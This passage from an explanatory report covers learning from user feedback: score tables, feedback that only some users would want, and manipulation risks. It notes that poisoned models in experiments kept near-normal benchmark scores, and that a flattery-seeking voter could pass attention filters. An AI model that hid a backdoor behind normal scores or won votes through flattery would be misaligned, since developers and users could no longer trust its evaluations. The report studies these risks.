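| Replies marked as praised or criticised | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random prompts, without feedback | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers that use the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint gave the best results on short questions, but on harder ones the models did better with new answers written without it. Much of the improvement over the untrained models probably came from imitating GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model.

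These scores may understate the value of feedback, because they came from an AI judge. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* examined real complaints that a model could resolve only by seeing the feedback. A strong judge preferred the corrected reply in 34% to 54% of these cases. However, the paper also relied on an AI model to identify which replies had resolved the complaint, and on real conversations that model's agreement with human annotators was weak (0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

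The study also found that only 47.9% of the complaints and corrections should apply to everyone who asks the same question. A user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has given useful feedback, but a shared model shouldn't make every pasta recipe vegan. About half of the feedback in such logs could therefore mislead a shared model even if every user is honest and correct.

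### Filters and manipulation

OpenAI, Cursor and Meta describe no case in which hostile users changed a released model through their ratings. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because poisoned models in experiments kept nearly normal benchmark scores. Han and colleagues did see adversarial reactions in their data. A simple safety filter had barely reduced the predictor's bias against valid refusals, so they kept those reactions and relied on the separate safety reward to limit the damage.

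Published accounts of how companies audit feedback are also scarce. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), from a collaboration with eBay, calls feedback tools an important but understudied layer of governance. The *CharacterFlywheel* team removes near-duplicate prompts and limits any one character to 3% of the conversations it selects. These rules are meant to keep the data varied, but they would also make it harder to flood training with messages about a single character.

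In *RSI Arena* (2026), a small public contest, visitors at a conference and online compared anonymous models over four days. The organisers counted a vote only if the visitor had had time to read both answers, and they excluded browsers whose votes mostly failed this test. Of 1,685 votes, 1,291 passed these checks. In a second round, 1,319 of 1,444 passed, and voters answered 161 of 167 attention checks correctly. Such filters remove careless votes, but a patient attacker or an attentive visitor who likes flattery would pass them.
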